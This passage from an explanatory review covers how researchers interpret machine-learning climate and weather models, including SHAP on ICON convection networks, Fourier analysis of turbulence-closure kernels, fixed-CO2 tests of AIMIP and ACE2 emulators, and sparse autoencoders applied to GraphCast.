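The agreement is impressive for equations without rotation, given that NN-unstable failed outside the tropics, where rotation matters a great deal. But the researchers calculated the gradients after a coupled run had already crashed, using the atmospheric state where they had traced the crash to its start. Someone with a new network would have to guess which state to use. They also don't recommend the noise as a general cure, since large amounts of it push the inputs outside the training data.

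### Rain as a sign of convection

In *Interpretable multiscale Machine Learning-Based Parameterizations of Convection for ICON*, Heuer, Schwabe and colleagues (2023) used SHAP and found a similar confusion of cause and effect. ICON is a weather and climate model used in Germany. They took two months of ICON simulations of the tropical Atlantic on a 2.5 km grid, averaged them to 80 km and trained several types of model to predict the subgrid fluxes. The best model offline was a U-Net, a convolutional network that compresses the column of air in stages and then expands it again. It explained about 90% of the variance.

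SHAP assigned more than half of the total contribution to one input, the amount of rain in the air, and the second-largest share to snow. Convection causes most tropical rain, so rain in the stored data shows that convection is already under way. In a coupled run, however, the network has to start the convection that produces the rain, and it will rarely do so if it relies on rain as a sign of convection.

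The researchers retrained the U-Net without rain and snow as inputs. The explained variance fell by only about 3 percentage points, so the other inputs contained nearly the same information, and offline accuracy gave little reason to prefer the version without rain. The researchers did not try another stored data set, because rain would have been present there too and the fault would have stayed hidden.

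They then put both versions into ICON and started ten 180-day runs for each set-up. Some runs used the U-Net everywhere, while others used it only in the tropics and kept ICON's conventional scheme for the rest of the world.

| | With rain and snow as inputs | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net used worldwide | All runs failed after 6–18 hours | About 115 days on average; two of ten runs reached 180 |
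| U-Net used only in the tropics | All runs reached 180 days | All runs reached 180 days |
| Extreme rain in the tropics | 1.3 mm per hour | 13.1 mm per hour |

The last row gives the 99.99th percentile of rainfall during the first two weeks of a tropics-only run. It was 18.4 mm per hour in the fine simulation and 6.7 mm per hour with the conventional scheme. The full U-Net also produced far too little rain on average, as one would expect if it needed rain to start convection.

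The rain deficit is better evidence for the explanation than the crashes are, because it is a specific error that follows from the explanation and would not have been obvious from the offline score. In the tropics, near its training region, the full U-Net ran for 180 days despite the reversed relationship, so its worldwide failures also depended on climates absent from its training data. And because the researchers did not remove two other inputs for comparison, part of the gain in stability could come from having fewer inputs.

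Even without rain and snow, the U-Net had flaws as a parameterization. After a month, water vapour over the tropics had lost most of its structure and become a smooth band, and in the global runs water vapour near the poles fell below zero. Heuer and colleagues also computed SHAP values for a model made of decision trees, which was nearly as accurate offline as the U-Net. The values were scattered with no recognisable physical pattern, and Heuer and colleagues expected the model to perform poorly outside its training data, but they did not test this by coupling it to ICON.

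### Convolution kernels as filters

Turbulence researchers face the same problem of missing small scales, and call their parameterizations closures. They often use convolutional networks, in which each layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across a map of the flow and computes weighted sums of neighbouring values. The weights look meaningless, but a Fourier transform shows how a kernel changes waves of each length.

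Suppose that a kernel in one dimension has weights wₙ at distances of n grid points. Its effect on a wave of wavenumber k is to multiply it by

W(k) = Σₙ wₙ · e^(−ikn)

The following kernels, made up for illustration, show how this works.

| Kernel | Uniform field | Wave of 4 grid points | Wave of 2 grid points | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 1)/4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Low-pass |
| (−1, 0, 2, 0, −1)/4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Band-pass |
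| (−1, 2, −1)/4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | High-pass |

A low-pass filter keeps the broad features of the flow and removes the fine ones. A high-pass filter does the reverse, and a band-pass filter keeps an intermediate range.

Subel, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the physics of transfer learning a data-driven subgrid-scale closure*, applied this to an eleven-layer network for two-dimensional turbulence, in which most layers have 4,096 kernels of 5 by 5 weights. They padded each kernel with zeros to the full 128 by 128 grid, took its Fourier transform and clustered the results. The clusters were low-pass, band-pass and high-pass filters, or combinations of them.

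Every convolution kernel is a filter, because sliding the same weights across a map multiplies each wave by a fixed factor. The finding is that training produced recognisable types of filter. This makes sense for turbulence, where the missing small-scale term depends on how eddies of different sizes interact. But between layers the network sets negative values to zero, which mixes wavelengths. A kernel's Fourier transform therefore describes one step of the calculation exactly, but not the whole network.

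### Choosing a layer to retrain

The researchers wanted to adapt a trained closure to a new flow with little data, a technique known as transfer learning. They retrained one or a few layers on a tenth of the original amount of data and left the rest unchanged. Experience with photographs suggests retraining the layers nearest the output, because early layers detect general features such as edges. They tried this on three pairs of flows:

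- from turbulence that dies away to turbulence driven by a constant force
- from a Reynolds number of 1,000 to one of 100,000, which adds much finer eddies
- from driving at short wavelengths to driving at long ones.

In all three pairs, layer 2 was the best single layer to retrain, although retraining layer 5 as well improved the first pair further. In coupled runs, the retrained closure reproduced the correct distribution of energy over eddy sizes. For the first pair, retraining layer 10 instead left the closure as poor as it was without retraining. For the third pair, retraining layer 10 worked almost as well as retraining layer 2 in the coupled run, although it had scored lower offline.

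The Fourier transforms give a plausible reason. The missing term differed between the old and new flows at large scales, among others, so the network had to process large scales differently. Retraining layer 2 turned a few nearly inactive kernels into clear low-pass filters. Retraining layer 10 mostly produced complicated filters, some of them band-pass or high-pass, and hardly changed the network's large-scale output. Only a few of the 4,096 kernels changed much in either case, so the researchers could examine them individually.

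This explained why a layer was best only after the retraining. To predict the best layer beforehand, Subel and colleagues used the loss landscape. They gave the original network data from the new flow, shifted the weights of one layer by varying amounts in two random directions, and plotted the error. The plots for the early layers were smooth with low errors, which suggests that training can easily improve those layers. This method correctly identified the best layers without any retraining. But Subel and colleagues already knew the answer from trying all combinations of up to three layers, so a fair test would need a new pair of flows. They also caution that the best layer may be different for other networks and problems.

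One could test the filter explanation directly by resetting the few new low-pass filters to their old weights and checking whether the improvement disappears.

### The same analysis for ocean eddies

In *Fourier analysis of the physics of transfer learning for data-driven subgrid-scale models*, Darman, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on a two-layer ocean model. They trained a nine-layer network on a flow full of round eddies, then applied it to a flow with larger eddies and to two flows with long east–west jets. They retrained only the second layer, following the turbulence study, and did not test whether that was the best layer to retrain.

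The original network failed on the new flows because its internal signals were too weak from the early layers onward, so its output underestimated the missing term. Retraining the second layer on 2% or 10% of the new data strengthened the signals there, and the correction carried through the later layers. Filters that still responded most strongly to the same wavelength became stronger, and many others shifted to longer waves.

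The kernels again formed groups, including low-pass filters, high-pass filters and Gabor filters, which respond to waves of a certain length and direction. The groups were much the same for all four flows, although jets might be expected to produce more filters with an east–west orientation. The types of filter therefore do not show which physics a network has learned. Darman and colleagues acknowledge that clustering is only a starting point and does not fully explain how the kernels process information at different scales. They described each kernel by its strongest wavelength, although some have several strong ones, and their measure of how the filters shifted ignored direction.

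The coupled runs revealed less than the offline tests, which shows that a coupled model can hide a network's faults as well as magnify them. In one of the new flows, the original network did as well as the retrained one despite scoring lower offline. The ocean model artificially damps small scales to stay stable, and this damping can hide the benefit of a better closure. Even a run without any closure reproduced the average flow well.

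### How far a network has to look

Kernel size also limits which inputs can affect an output. In a convolutional network, the output at one height depends only on a range of heights around it, called the receptive field. Each layer with a kernel κ levels tall adds κ − 1 levels to this range.

Pahlavan, Hassanzadeh and Alexander (2024), in *On the importance of learning non-local dynamics for stable data-driven climate modeling*, tested whether this number predicts behaviour in a coupled model. They used a one-dimensional model of the quasi-biennial oscillation, in which the winds high above the equator switch between easterly and westerly about every 28 months. Gravity waves from below drive the switch. The networks predicted the force of these waves on the wind, and all of them explained about 99% of the variance offline.

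One network had a receptive field of 19 levels in a model with 35, and its wind reversals came at erratic intervals. Another with the same number of weights but a receptive field of 55 levels ran correctly for 1,000 simulated years. To test whether this pattern was general, the researchers trained 180 networks for models with 11 to 179 levels. The networks behaved correctly only if the receptive field was larger than the number of levels. Offline error could not distinguish good networks from bad ones, since some with nearly identical errors behaved very differently.

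This rule holds because a wave loses strength on its way up, so the force at the top depends on the wind at every height below. The gradients of the trained networks confirmed that those with a large receptive field used the wind near the bottom to predict the force near the top, while the network with a receptive field of 19 levels could not.

This result is consistent with the earlier one on convection, where removing distant inputs cured the instability, because the distant inputs play different causal roles in the two cases. Humidity in the upper atmosphere is largely a consequence of convection below, whereas wind in the lower levels affects the waves that arrive above. A stable network needs access to distant inputs that affect what it predicts, but should not be able to use those that result from it.

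With 180 networks, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison of two or three, but its scope is narrower. The receptive field depends only on the architecture, not on what a particular network has learned, and in fully connected networks it always covers the whole column. For those networks, only the gradients can show which heights matter, and Pahlavan and colleagues did not test gradients as a predictor across many networks. "Unstable" here means irregular wind reversals, which are a milder failure than a crash.

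### Explanations and coupled models since 2025

In *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes*, Ismaili, Jnglin Wills and Beucler (2026) proposed a quick stability check based on SHAP. Their network predicts the fluxes that weather fronts and similar systems produce over the Gulf Stream. For each height, they used SHAP values to estimate whether extra heat, moisture or wind there leads to a flux that carries the excess away. It did for temperature at every height, but not for moisture in the two lowest levels, which could therefore amplify a disturbance.

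They did not run the network in a climate model, and they say the check is no substitute for doing so. The check covers one quantity at a time over a single step, so it leaves out the interaction with the wind that was essential in the gravity-wave calculation.

Their study also shows the risk of relying on SHAP alone to choose inputs. When they retrained the network with vertical air speed as an additional input, its accuracy improved by about 20%, but SHAP attributed a rather small contribution to this input. One reason is that vertical speed mattered most in heavy, organised rain, which made up only 0.2% of the data and so had little effect on an average over all samples.

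An explanation of the network would not have revealed the main problem with using vertical speed as an input. Ismaili and colleagues compared the vertical speeds in the training data, which they had averaged from a fine simulation, with those in an ordinary coarse simulation. The strongest upward speeds were more than twice as large in the training data. The averaged values probably contain traces of the small-scale motions that the network is supposed to predict, and a coarse climate model cannot supply those traces. The researchers recommend leaving vertical speed out of the inputs.

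Coupled models have become more stable, mostly through changes in training and design. In *Beyond the Training Data*, Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025) ran ICON for 20 years with a network for convection. They added noise to the inputs during training to improve stability, and mixed in the conventional scheme wherever the network's confidence was low. *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering* (2025) describes a five-year run of the ARP-GEM climate model with a network that first determines whether deep convection occurs. The network's developers had no stability problems, but they caution that this may change if networks replace other parameterizations too. For example, a response that is harmless when coupled to a conventional radiation scheme could grow when coupled to a learned one.

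## Climate emulators: testing whether the right trend has the right cause

In ICON, a network learned to treat rain as a cause of convection. Emulators of the whole atmosphere can similarly attribute decades-long trends to the wrong cause. Since about 1980, carbon dioxide (CO2), sea surface temperature and land temperature have risen together, so an emulator can produce the right warming over land from the wrong input.

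### Attribution maps of climate emulators

Early attempts to check climate emulators used attribution maps. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance in a Deep Learning Climate Emulator*, explained a convolutional network that predicts North Atlantic sea surface temperature one, six or nine months ahead from maps of the previous 36 months. The data came from a long climate simulation with constant external conditions. Their main method was DeepLIFT, which divides the difference between a prediction and a reference prediction among the inputs. Integrated gradients and a version of SHAP gave almost the same maps. At every location they tried, the contributions came from a small surrounding area, and earlier months mattered more for longer forecasts.

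To check this, they blanked out a small region of the input maps. The prediction changed only around that region, which is good evidence that the explanation maps were faithful. They concluded that local processes dominate the climate at these scales, but also, after talking to a climate scientist, that the emulator wrongly neglects distant influences and needs a different architecture. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, and the second is safer because the explanation maps describe the network rather than the ocean. The data preparation may also have encouraged the fault. Xu and colleagues had smoothed the temperatures with a 12-month moving average, so next month's map shares eleven of its twelve months with the latest input. Copying nearby values therefore gives an excellent forecast, and training does little to push the network beyond that.

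In a study of regional climate models, local maps were evidence in an emulator's favour. A regional model takes the output of a coarse global model, called the driving model, at the borders of a region and simulates the weather inside on a fine grid. In *Transferability and explainability of deep learning emulators for regional climate model projections*, Baño-Medina, Iturbide and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks to predict the daily temperatures of one regional model, ALADIN63, at 8,836 land points around the Alps. They used ALADIN63 simulations with three driving models and compared two training designs.

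In the perfect prognosis (PP) design, the network's inputs are ALADIN63's large-scale weather, averaged onto a coarse grid. In the model output statistics (MOS) design, the inputs come from the driving model. ALADIN63 develops its own weather inside the region, so on any given day a front may be in different places in the two models. The MOS network therefore trains on inputs and outputs that only partly match.

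The integrated-gradients maps for PP were centred on the place whose temperature the network was predicting, and they looked much the same for all three driving models. The MOS maps were often spread out or displaced, and they changed from one driving model to the next. Baño-Medina and colleagues suggest that a network is more likely to find useful correlations anywhere in the region when its inputs match the output poorly. They did not test the maps for faithfulness, but an artefact of integrated gradients alone would probably have affected both designs.

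The maps were less useful for judging whether an emulator would work with new inputs. An emulator that replaces ALADIN63 has to run on a driving model's output. When the PP network received this output instead of ALADIN63's own weather, its typical error rose from about 1°C to slightly above the MOS network's 2–3°C. Correcting the systematic differences between the driving model's weather and ALADIN63's reduced the PP network's average biases below those of the MOS network. With this correction, PP can be used for new periods and emission scenarios with the same driving model, although earlier studies had recommended MOS based on ordinary scores.

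Both designs failed with a new driving model. Each driving model's large-scale temperatures differ from ALADIN63's in a different way, sometimes in opposite directions, and a network trained with one model has no information about the others. The stable, local PP maps suggested a sensible relationship between weather and temperature, but the failure came from errors in the inputs, which the maps do not show.

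Attribution maps are also awkward for studying trends, because each map explains one prediction and a 34-year trend emerges from about 50,000 six-hour steps. Researchers have therefore turned to interventions, in which they rerun the emulator over the past few decades with one input changed.

### Eight emulators and one ocean

A fair comparison requires emulators with the same training data and task. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) describes such a comparison, the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP). Six research groups submitted eight emulators trained on ERA5 data, nominally from 1979 to 2014. Each emulator simulates the atmosphere from late 1978 to the end of 2024, so the last ten years serve as a test. The organisers supply the observed monthly sea surface temperature and sea ice, and the emulator produces the rest of the climate, including land temperature.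 Climate scientists have tested physics-based models this way since 1989.

The emulators receive no information about CO2, ozone or aerosols (fine particles, many of them from pollution). The organisers left out CO2 because it rises steadily, so an emulator could use it to infer the date and memorise when major El Niños happened instead of learning how the atmosphere responds to them.

In *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026) compared the results with ERA5 and with physics-based models. Between 1981 and 2014, land warmed by 0.96 K in ERA5. The 5–95% range of warming was 0.63 to 1.06 K across physics-based model runs and −0.28 to 1.18 K across emulator runs. The negative values come from one emulator, MD-1.5, but without it the range is still 0.26 to 1.24 K. Since the emulators learned from the same record, most of this spread must come from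 how their developers designed and trained them.

The AIMIP organisers also asked for runs with the whole ocean 4 K warmer. In physics-based models, the land then warms by more than 4 K. The table combines Baxter and colleagues' findings on past warming with Henn and colleagues' findings on the warmer ocean.

| Emulator | Land warming, 1981–2014 | Land temperature with the ocean 4 K warmer |
|---|---|---|
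| NeuralGCM (two versions) | Close to ERA5 | Rises more than over the ocean |
| DLESyM | Too weak | Rises more than over the ocean |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Similar to physics-based models, with sudden jumps | Rises, but not more than over the ocean |
| cBottle-1.3 | Similar to ERA5, then too cold after 2014 | Falls |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Very weak | Falls |
| MD-1.5 | Slight cooling | Falls |

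Some of the better results need qualification. DLESyM fills in the land with sea temperatures interpolated from the nearest oceans. Its developers added the 4 K to these values too, so the emulator received part of the land warming as an input. In the ArchesWeather runs, the land temperature jumps sometime between 1981 and 1994, and the jump starts in the stratosphere. Allowing for it lowers the ratio of land to ocean warming by 34% in ArchesWeather and 19% in ArchesWeatherGen.

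An emulator can also disagree with ERA5 without being wrong. In ERA5, the lower tropical atmosphere dried until the 1990s, and none of the emulators fully reproduces this. The drying is not consistent across other reanalyses and may be an artefact of how ERA5 combined its observations.

### Holding carbon dioxide fixed

To test the effect of removing the rise in CO2, Baxter and colleagues needed an emulator whose inputs include the global CO2 concentration. They used ACE2-ERA5, an older model from the Allen Institute for AI that is related to ACE2.1-ERA5 but is not one of the eight AIMIP emulators. They ran it 37 times with the observed sea temperatures and the observed rise in CO2, then repeated all 37 runs with the same sea temperatures but with CO2 held at its average over the training years.

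With CO2 fixed, the land no longer warmed. The warming of the tropical atmosphere, which ACE2-ERA5 had otherwise reproduced well, also fell to nearly zero.

Physics-based models behave differently. Given observed sea temperatures and all other influences, they simulated an average land warming of 0.90 K. Given the same sea temperatures but with the other influences held at pre-industrial levels, they still simulated 0.60 K, two thirds as much. Most of the land warming in these models comes through the ocean, which warms and moistens the air that then moves over land.

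The comparison is not exact, because the physics-based runs fix aerosols, ozone and other greenhouse gases as well as CO2, and at older levels. These differences could change the 0.60 K somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between keeping two thirds of the warming and keeping none.

The result may also explain an earlier finding. In *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends*, Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025) found that ACE2-ERA5 reproduced warming at different heights outside the tropics better than NeuralGCM did. This surprised them because NeuralGCM solves the equations of motion and ACE2-ERA5 does not. They suggested that the CO2 input might have given ACE2-ERA5 an advantage, and it apparently did, but by supplying the trend directly.

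Some trends remained when CO2 was held fixed. Since 1981, summer winds over Europe have changed in a wave-like pattern. ACE2-ERA5 with fixed CO2 kept 31% of its trend by one measure of this pattern and 68% by another, while the physics-based models with fixed influences kept 31% and 69%. The close agreement may be partly luck, since both kinds of model make the pattern much too weak to begin with, but it suggests that ACE2-ERA5 does not use CO2 as a substitute for everything.

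*ACE2* (2024) had already reported the problem in a fixed-CO2 run of ACE2-SHiELD, a version trained on output from the physics-based model SHiELD instead of ERA5. The run lost much of its surface warming, mainly over land at high latitudes. The developers noted that the slow warming of the ocean by CO2 may be difficult to learn from changes over six hours.

The latest version has the same fault. According to *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026), fixing CO2 at its 1940 level cuts the global warming trend to roughly half of ERA5's. This is about the same as losing all the land warming. Land covers less than a third of the Earth but warmed 2.78 times as fast as the ocean in ERA5, so it contributed about half of the global trend. The ocean's half remains in this experiment because the sea temperatures are an input.

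### Omitted variables and shortcuts

Baxter and colleagues describe two ways an emulator can get the right trend for the wrong reason. Omitted-variable bias occurs when a model lacks an input that matters and assigns the missing input's effect to another input that varies with it. A shortcut is a relationship that predicts the outcome well in the training data but does not reflect what causes it.

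A simplified calculation shows the difference. Let S be the warming of the sea and C the rise in CO2 and other outside influences, each scaled from 0 in 1981 to 1 in 2014. The physics-based models' averages then correspond to a land warming of 0.6·S + 0.3·C.

| Model | Formula | Both rise | Only the sea warms | Only C rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 0.6·S + 0.3·C | 0.9 K | 0.6 K | 0.3 K |
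| Emulator without C as an input | 0.9·S | 0.9 K | 0.9 K | 0 K |
| Emulator that uses C as a shortcut | 0.9·C | 0.9 K | 0 K | 0.9 K |

All three formulas give the same result when S and C rise together, so we cannot distinguish them by comparing their results with the historical trend. ACE2-ERA5 behaves much like the formula in the last row.

The second row makes the AIMIP emulators harder to score. They receive sea temperatures but no outside influences, so a physically consistent emulator should warm the land by about 0.6 K, which is less than in ERA5. NeuralGCM's close match with ERA5 may therefore include some omitted-variable bias. This bias is harmless in a simulation of the past but would matter in a future where CO2 and sea temperature no longer rise in the same proportion, for instance if emissions stopped while the ocean was still adjusting.

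In the real record, S and C are not perfectly correlated, because El Niño warms the tropical Pacific for about a year while CO2 rises smoothly. Emulators could in principle learn from this how the sea affects the land, and Henn and colleagues found that most of them reproduce the effects of El Niño slightly better than a physics-based model does. But El Niño differs from a slow warming of the whole ocean, and ACE2.1-ERA5 handles El Niño well yet hardly warms the land when the whole ocean is warmer.

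### A cooling stratosphere and a memorised wind cycle

The stratosphere provides a clearer case of omitted-variable bias. Rising CO2 and the loss of ozone have cooled it over recent decades. Most AIMIP emulators reproduce this cooling, although they receive neither CO2 nor ozone as an input. They have presumably learned from ERA5 that the stratosphere is colder when the sea is warmer. Such an emulator would probably simulate a cooling stratosphere whenever the ocean warmed, even if CO2 stayed constant.

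When CO2 is held fixed, the stratosphere in ACE2-ERA5 stops cooling, as physics predicts. The emulator uses CO2 correctly for stratospheric temperature but incorrectly for temperature over land, so a single successful test is little evidence about its other outputs.

Baxter and colleagues also looked for simple memorisation in the quasi-biennial oscillation, the wind cycle high above the equator. The atmosphere generates this cycle itself, so sea temperatures should not determine its timing. Only cBottle-1.3 reproduced the cycle. Its winds had a correlation of 0.98 with ERA5 from 1980 to 2014, but −0.1 from 2015 to 2024, after the training period.

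cBottle generates each state of the atmosphere separately, so it cannot carry an oscillation forward from one month to the next. Baxter and colleagues conclude that it recognises the sea temperature pattern of a particular month and retrieves the winds that went with it. Leaving out CO2 therefore did not remove every possible clock, because a detailed map of the ocean can also identify the date.

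cBottle did not memorise land temperatures in this way. With the long-term trend removed, their correlation with ERA5 was 0.78 in the training years and 0.87 afterwards, although the land was on average 0.85 K too cold after 2014. Sea temperatures strongly influence land temperatures from year to year, so cBottle could learn a relationship that still held in new years.

Another check compares trends that should go together. The southern hemisphere's jet stream has moved towards the pole in summer. Theory links this shift to a growing temperature contrast, about 10 kilometres up, between the subtropics and the Antarctic region. Emulator runs with a larger increase in this contrast also tended to have a larger shift, with a correlation of 0.68. Leaving out the emulators that hardly warm lowers the correlation to 0.49, compared with 0.39 for physics-based models. But ACE2.1-ERA5 and ArchesWeatherGen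 shifted the jet without any increase in the contrast. Their jet trends would have passed a check that only compared those trends with ERA5.

### Is the fixed-CO2 run a fair test?

Because CO2 and sea temperature rose together in the training data, a run with 2014 sea temperatures and CO2 from an earlier decade gives the emulator a combination it has never seen. Masking inputs to test an attribution map creates the same problem. ACE2-ERA5 might use both inputs sensibly in ordinary conditions and respond strangely only when they conflict. The fixed-CO2 run shows that the emulator responds wrongly to this combination, but is weaker evidence about how the emulator produced the historical trend.

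Researchers could help separate these possibilities by making a smaller change, shifting CO2 by only a few years' worth, and checking whether the land temperature responds in proportion. The training data already contain slight mismatches between CO2 and sea temperature, because an El Niño year can be as warm as an ordinary year some time later.

Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, ran the fixed-CO2 experiment in both SHiELD and ACE2-SHiELD, so they had a correct answer to compare with the emulator's. They gave both models the observed sea temperatures and held only CO2 at its 1979 level, which avoids the inexact comparison with pre-industrial conditions. The emulator's global temperature rose by only about 0.3 K between 1980 and 2020, clearly less than SHiELD's. Its stratosphere stayed at the right temperature in the same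 run, so the unfamiliar inputs had not caused a general failure.

ACE2.1-ERA5's developers trained it without CO2. If ACE2-ERA5 had relied on CO2 even though an equally good relationship with the sea was available, ACE2.1-ERA5 should have learned that relationship instead. But it produced barely any warming over land. ACE2-ERA5's reliance on CO2 therefore seems to have hidden a real weakness in how these emulators pass warming from sea to land. The comparison is imperfect because ACE2.1-ERA5 also had a shorter training period and a slightly different network.

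NeuralGCM can simulate some effects of warming without CO2 data. In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) warmed the ocean in NeuralGCM by 1 to 4 K. The resulting global changes in temperature and rainfall were similar to those in physics-based models, even at 3 and 4 K, which is beyond most variation in its training data. Changes high in the atmosphere and in the stratospheric winds agreed less well. NeuralGCM's conventional solver uses the equations of motion to calculate how warm air moves from sea to land, which probably explains much of its success.

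### Training on separated causes

The best test of the explanation is to change the training data. If the correlation between CO2 and sea temperature causes the fault, data without this correlation should remove it. Clark and colleagues produced such data with SHiELD. In nine five-year simulations, they warmed the ocean by 1 K per year and changed the CO2 concentration at random every 30 days:

X(t) = 2^n(t) · X₀

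Here n(t) is a random number between −2 and 2, and X₀ is one, two or four times the recent CO2 concentration. CO2 therefore jumped between 0.25 and 16 times its recent concentration, independently of the ocean.

They trained a new emulator on these simulations, historical ones and simulations of climates in balance with higher CO2. A control emulator had the same architecture and number of training years, but no random-CO2 data. ACE2-SHiELD had cooled the land when the ocean was 4 K warmer. The new emulator reproduced SHiELD's temperature response with a typical error of 0.22 K, while the control was clearly less accurate. Since the two differed only in their training data, this is strong evidence that the correlation was a cause of the fault.

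The control emulator did reasonably well near the surface in the fixed-CO2 experiment, even though it failed harder tests. Simulations of balanced climates pair CO2 and sea temperature in a different proportion from the historical record, and that difference may have been enough for the emulator to handle this mild test. An emulator can therefore pass the fixed-CO2 test and still confuse the effects of CO2 and sea temperature.

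A sudden quadrupling of CO2 is a harder test. In SHiELD, the lower atmosphere warms slowly because the ocean takes years to warm. An older emulator, ACE2-SOM, jumped almost immediately towards the climate it had learned to associate with quadrupled CO2, while the ocean was still cool. The jump created energy from nothing. The new emulator followed SHiELD's gradual warming.

In this test, ACE2-SOM's rainfall changed in the right direction but for the wrong reason. More CO2 should slightly reduce rainfall at first, but ACE2-SOM reduced it by about ten times too much. Clark and colleagues traced the reduction mainly to a correction step that keeps the water budget balanced. The emulator had moistened the air far too quickly, and the correction cut the rain to compensate.

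In one of four 1,000-year runs of the new emulator, the simulated stratosphere suddenly dried out in year 506, and the global temperature then rose by 1.6 K within about eight years. Clark and colleagues have not found the reason.

This remedy doesn't work for emulators trained only on ERA5, because the real atmosphere has had only one history. Adding simulated data also adds the simulation's errors. Another approach is to calculate the effect of CO2 with conventional equations. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) uses a radiation program to calculate how a change in CO2 alters the heating of the air at each height, then feeds that heating into a modified version of ACE. Rainfall and evaporation decrease within days, as in a physics-based model. Clark and colleagues point out that this approach omits how changing clouds affect the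 heating, and that nobody has yet shown that it works in long simulations where the ocean can warm in response.

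## GraphCast: physical features found with sparse autoencoders

Holding CO2 fixed showed that ACE2-ERA5 takes its land warming from the wrong input, but it did not show how the network computes that warming. To learn that, researchers have to examine the hidden states between input and output. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) examines GraphCast's hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that other researchers had developed for language models.

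### Why single neurons are hard to read

GraphCast first converts the weather on its million grid points into vectors of 512 numbers, one for each of the 40,962 nodes in a coarser global mesh. Sixteen layers update these vectors by passing messages between connected nodes, and a last stage converts the result back into a weather map. MacMillan and Ouellette studied the vectors after layer 8.

Each of the 512 numbers is called a neuron. One neuron in a neural network can respond to several unrelated things, so mapping its value across the globe and looking for a matching weather pattern often fails. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more patterns than it has neurons by giving each pattern its own combination of neurons, called a direction. This works if only a few patterns occur in any one place.

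Here is a made-up network with two neurons and three patterns:

| Pattern | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclone | 1 | 0 |
| Sea ice | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Hot desert | −0.6 | −0.8 |

If neuron 1 has a value of −3, the cause could be either sea ice or desert with a strength of 5. Both neurons are needed to tell which. If neuron 2 has a value of 4, the cause is sea ice, because (−3, 4) is 5 times the sea-ice direction.

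Some researchers now dispute this account. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known examples of mixed neurons in image models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons in a language model. Using these descriptions, a second model could distinguish passages that a neuron responds to from random text with 95% accuracy. But they studied the hidden units inside each layer, whereas GraphCast's 512 numbers are running totals to which every layer adds its result. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found that single coordinates of the equivalent totals in a language model were no easier to interpret than random directions. The units inside GraphCast's layers may be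 easier to interpret than the numbers that MacMillan and Ouellette call neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary from the hidden states alone, without any labels such as "cyclone". For a node's vector v, it computes

α = TopK(W_enc · (v − b))

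v̂ = W_dec · α + b

The first equation encodes the vector v by using W_enc to give each feature a score, then TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The second equation decodes the result into the reconstruction v̂ by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength α. Each feature's direction is a column of W_dec with a length of 1. The vector b is a constant offset. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to reduce the squared difference between v and v̂.

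Suppose the dictionary contains the three directions in the table, W_enc scores a vector by its dot product with each direction, k is 1 and b is zero. For the vector (−3, 3), the scores are −3 for cyclone, 4.2 for sea ice and −0.6 for desert. TopK keeps only sea ice, so the reconstruction is 4.2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−2.52, 3.36). This is a distance of 0.6 from the original vector, and training would shift the directions slightly to reduce such errors.

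The main autoencoder for GraphCast has a dictionary of 4,096 features, 32 of which are active at each node. MacMillan and Ouellette trained it on 2.39 billion node vectors, obtained by running GraphCast for one six-hour step from every ERA5 state between 1979 and 2019. An extra training term rewarded the use of features that had long been inactive. All nodes share the dictionary, so each feature has a strength at every place and time, and researchers can plot it as they would rainfall.

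A dictionary can give a good reconstruction and still lack the directions the network uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial vectors of 100 numbers, each a sum of about 20 out of 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real networks, the TopK type used for GraphCast recovered 43% of the directions and three other types recovered 7–9%, yet all four explained about 71% of the variance. The directions they missed were mostly the rare ones, so an emulator may represent an uncommon kind of weather even if the dictionary has no feature for it.

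### A probe for cyclones

To find features that correspond to known weather events, MacMillan and Ouellette trained probes, small models that read a known quantity from a hidden state. Each took the strength α of one feature at one node and estimated the probability that the node lay inside a tropical cyclone:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(aα + c))

Training sets only a and c, which amounts to choosing how strong the feature must be to count as a cyclone. A probe this simple cannot work out by itself whether a cyclone is present, so its success would reveal more about the hidden state than the success of a larger probe, which might. The correct answers came from a data set in which volunteers and researchers had outlined cyclones on weather maps for 2019–2021. Nodes outside cyclones outnumbered those inside by about 10,000 to 1, so the training gave both groups equal weight.

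The F1 score measures how well the marked nodes match the real ones:

F1 = 2 × (correctly marked nodes) / (marked nodes + cyclone nodes)

If a storm covers 10 nodes and the probe marks 15, of which 6 are correct, the score is 12/25 = 0.48. The best cyclone feature, number 3243, also scored 0.48, while the best single neuron scored 0.01. With so few cyclone nodes, a random guess scores close to zero, so 0.48 is far above chance even for a feature chosen as the best of 4,096 candidates. The feature was active in all the major cyclone regions and followed individual storms such as Typhoon Hagibis in 2019.

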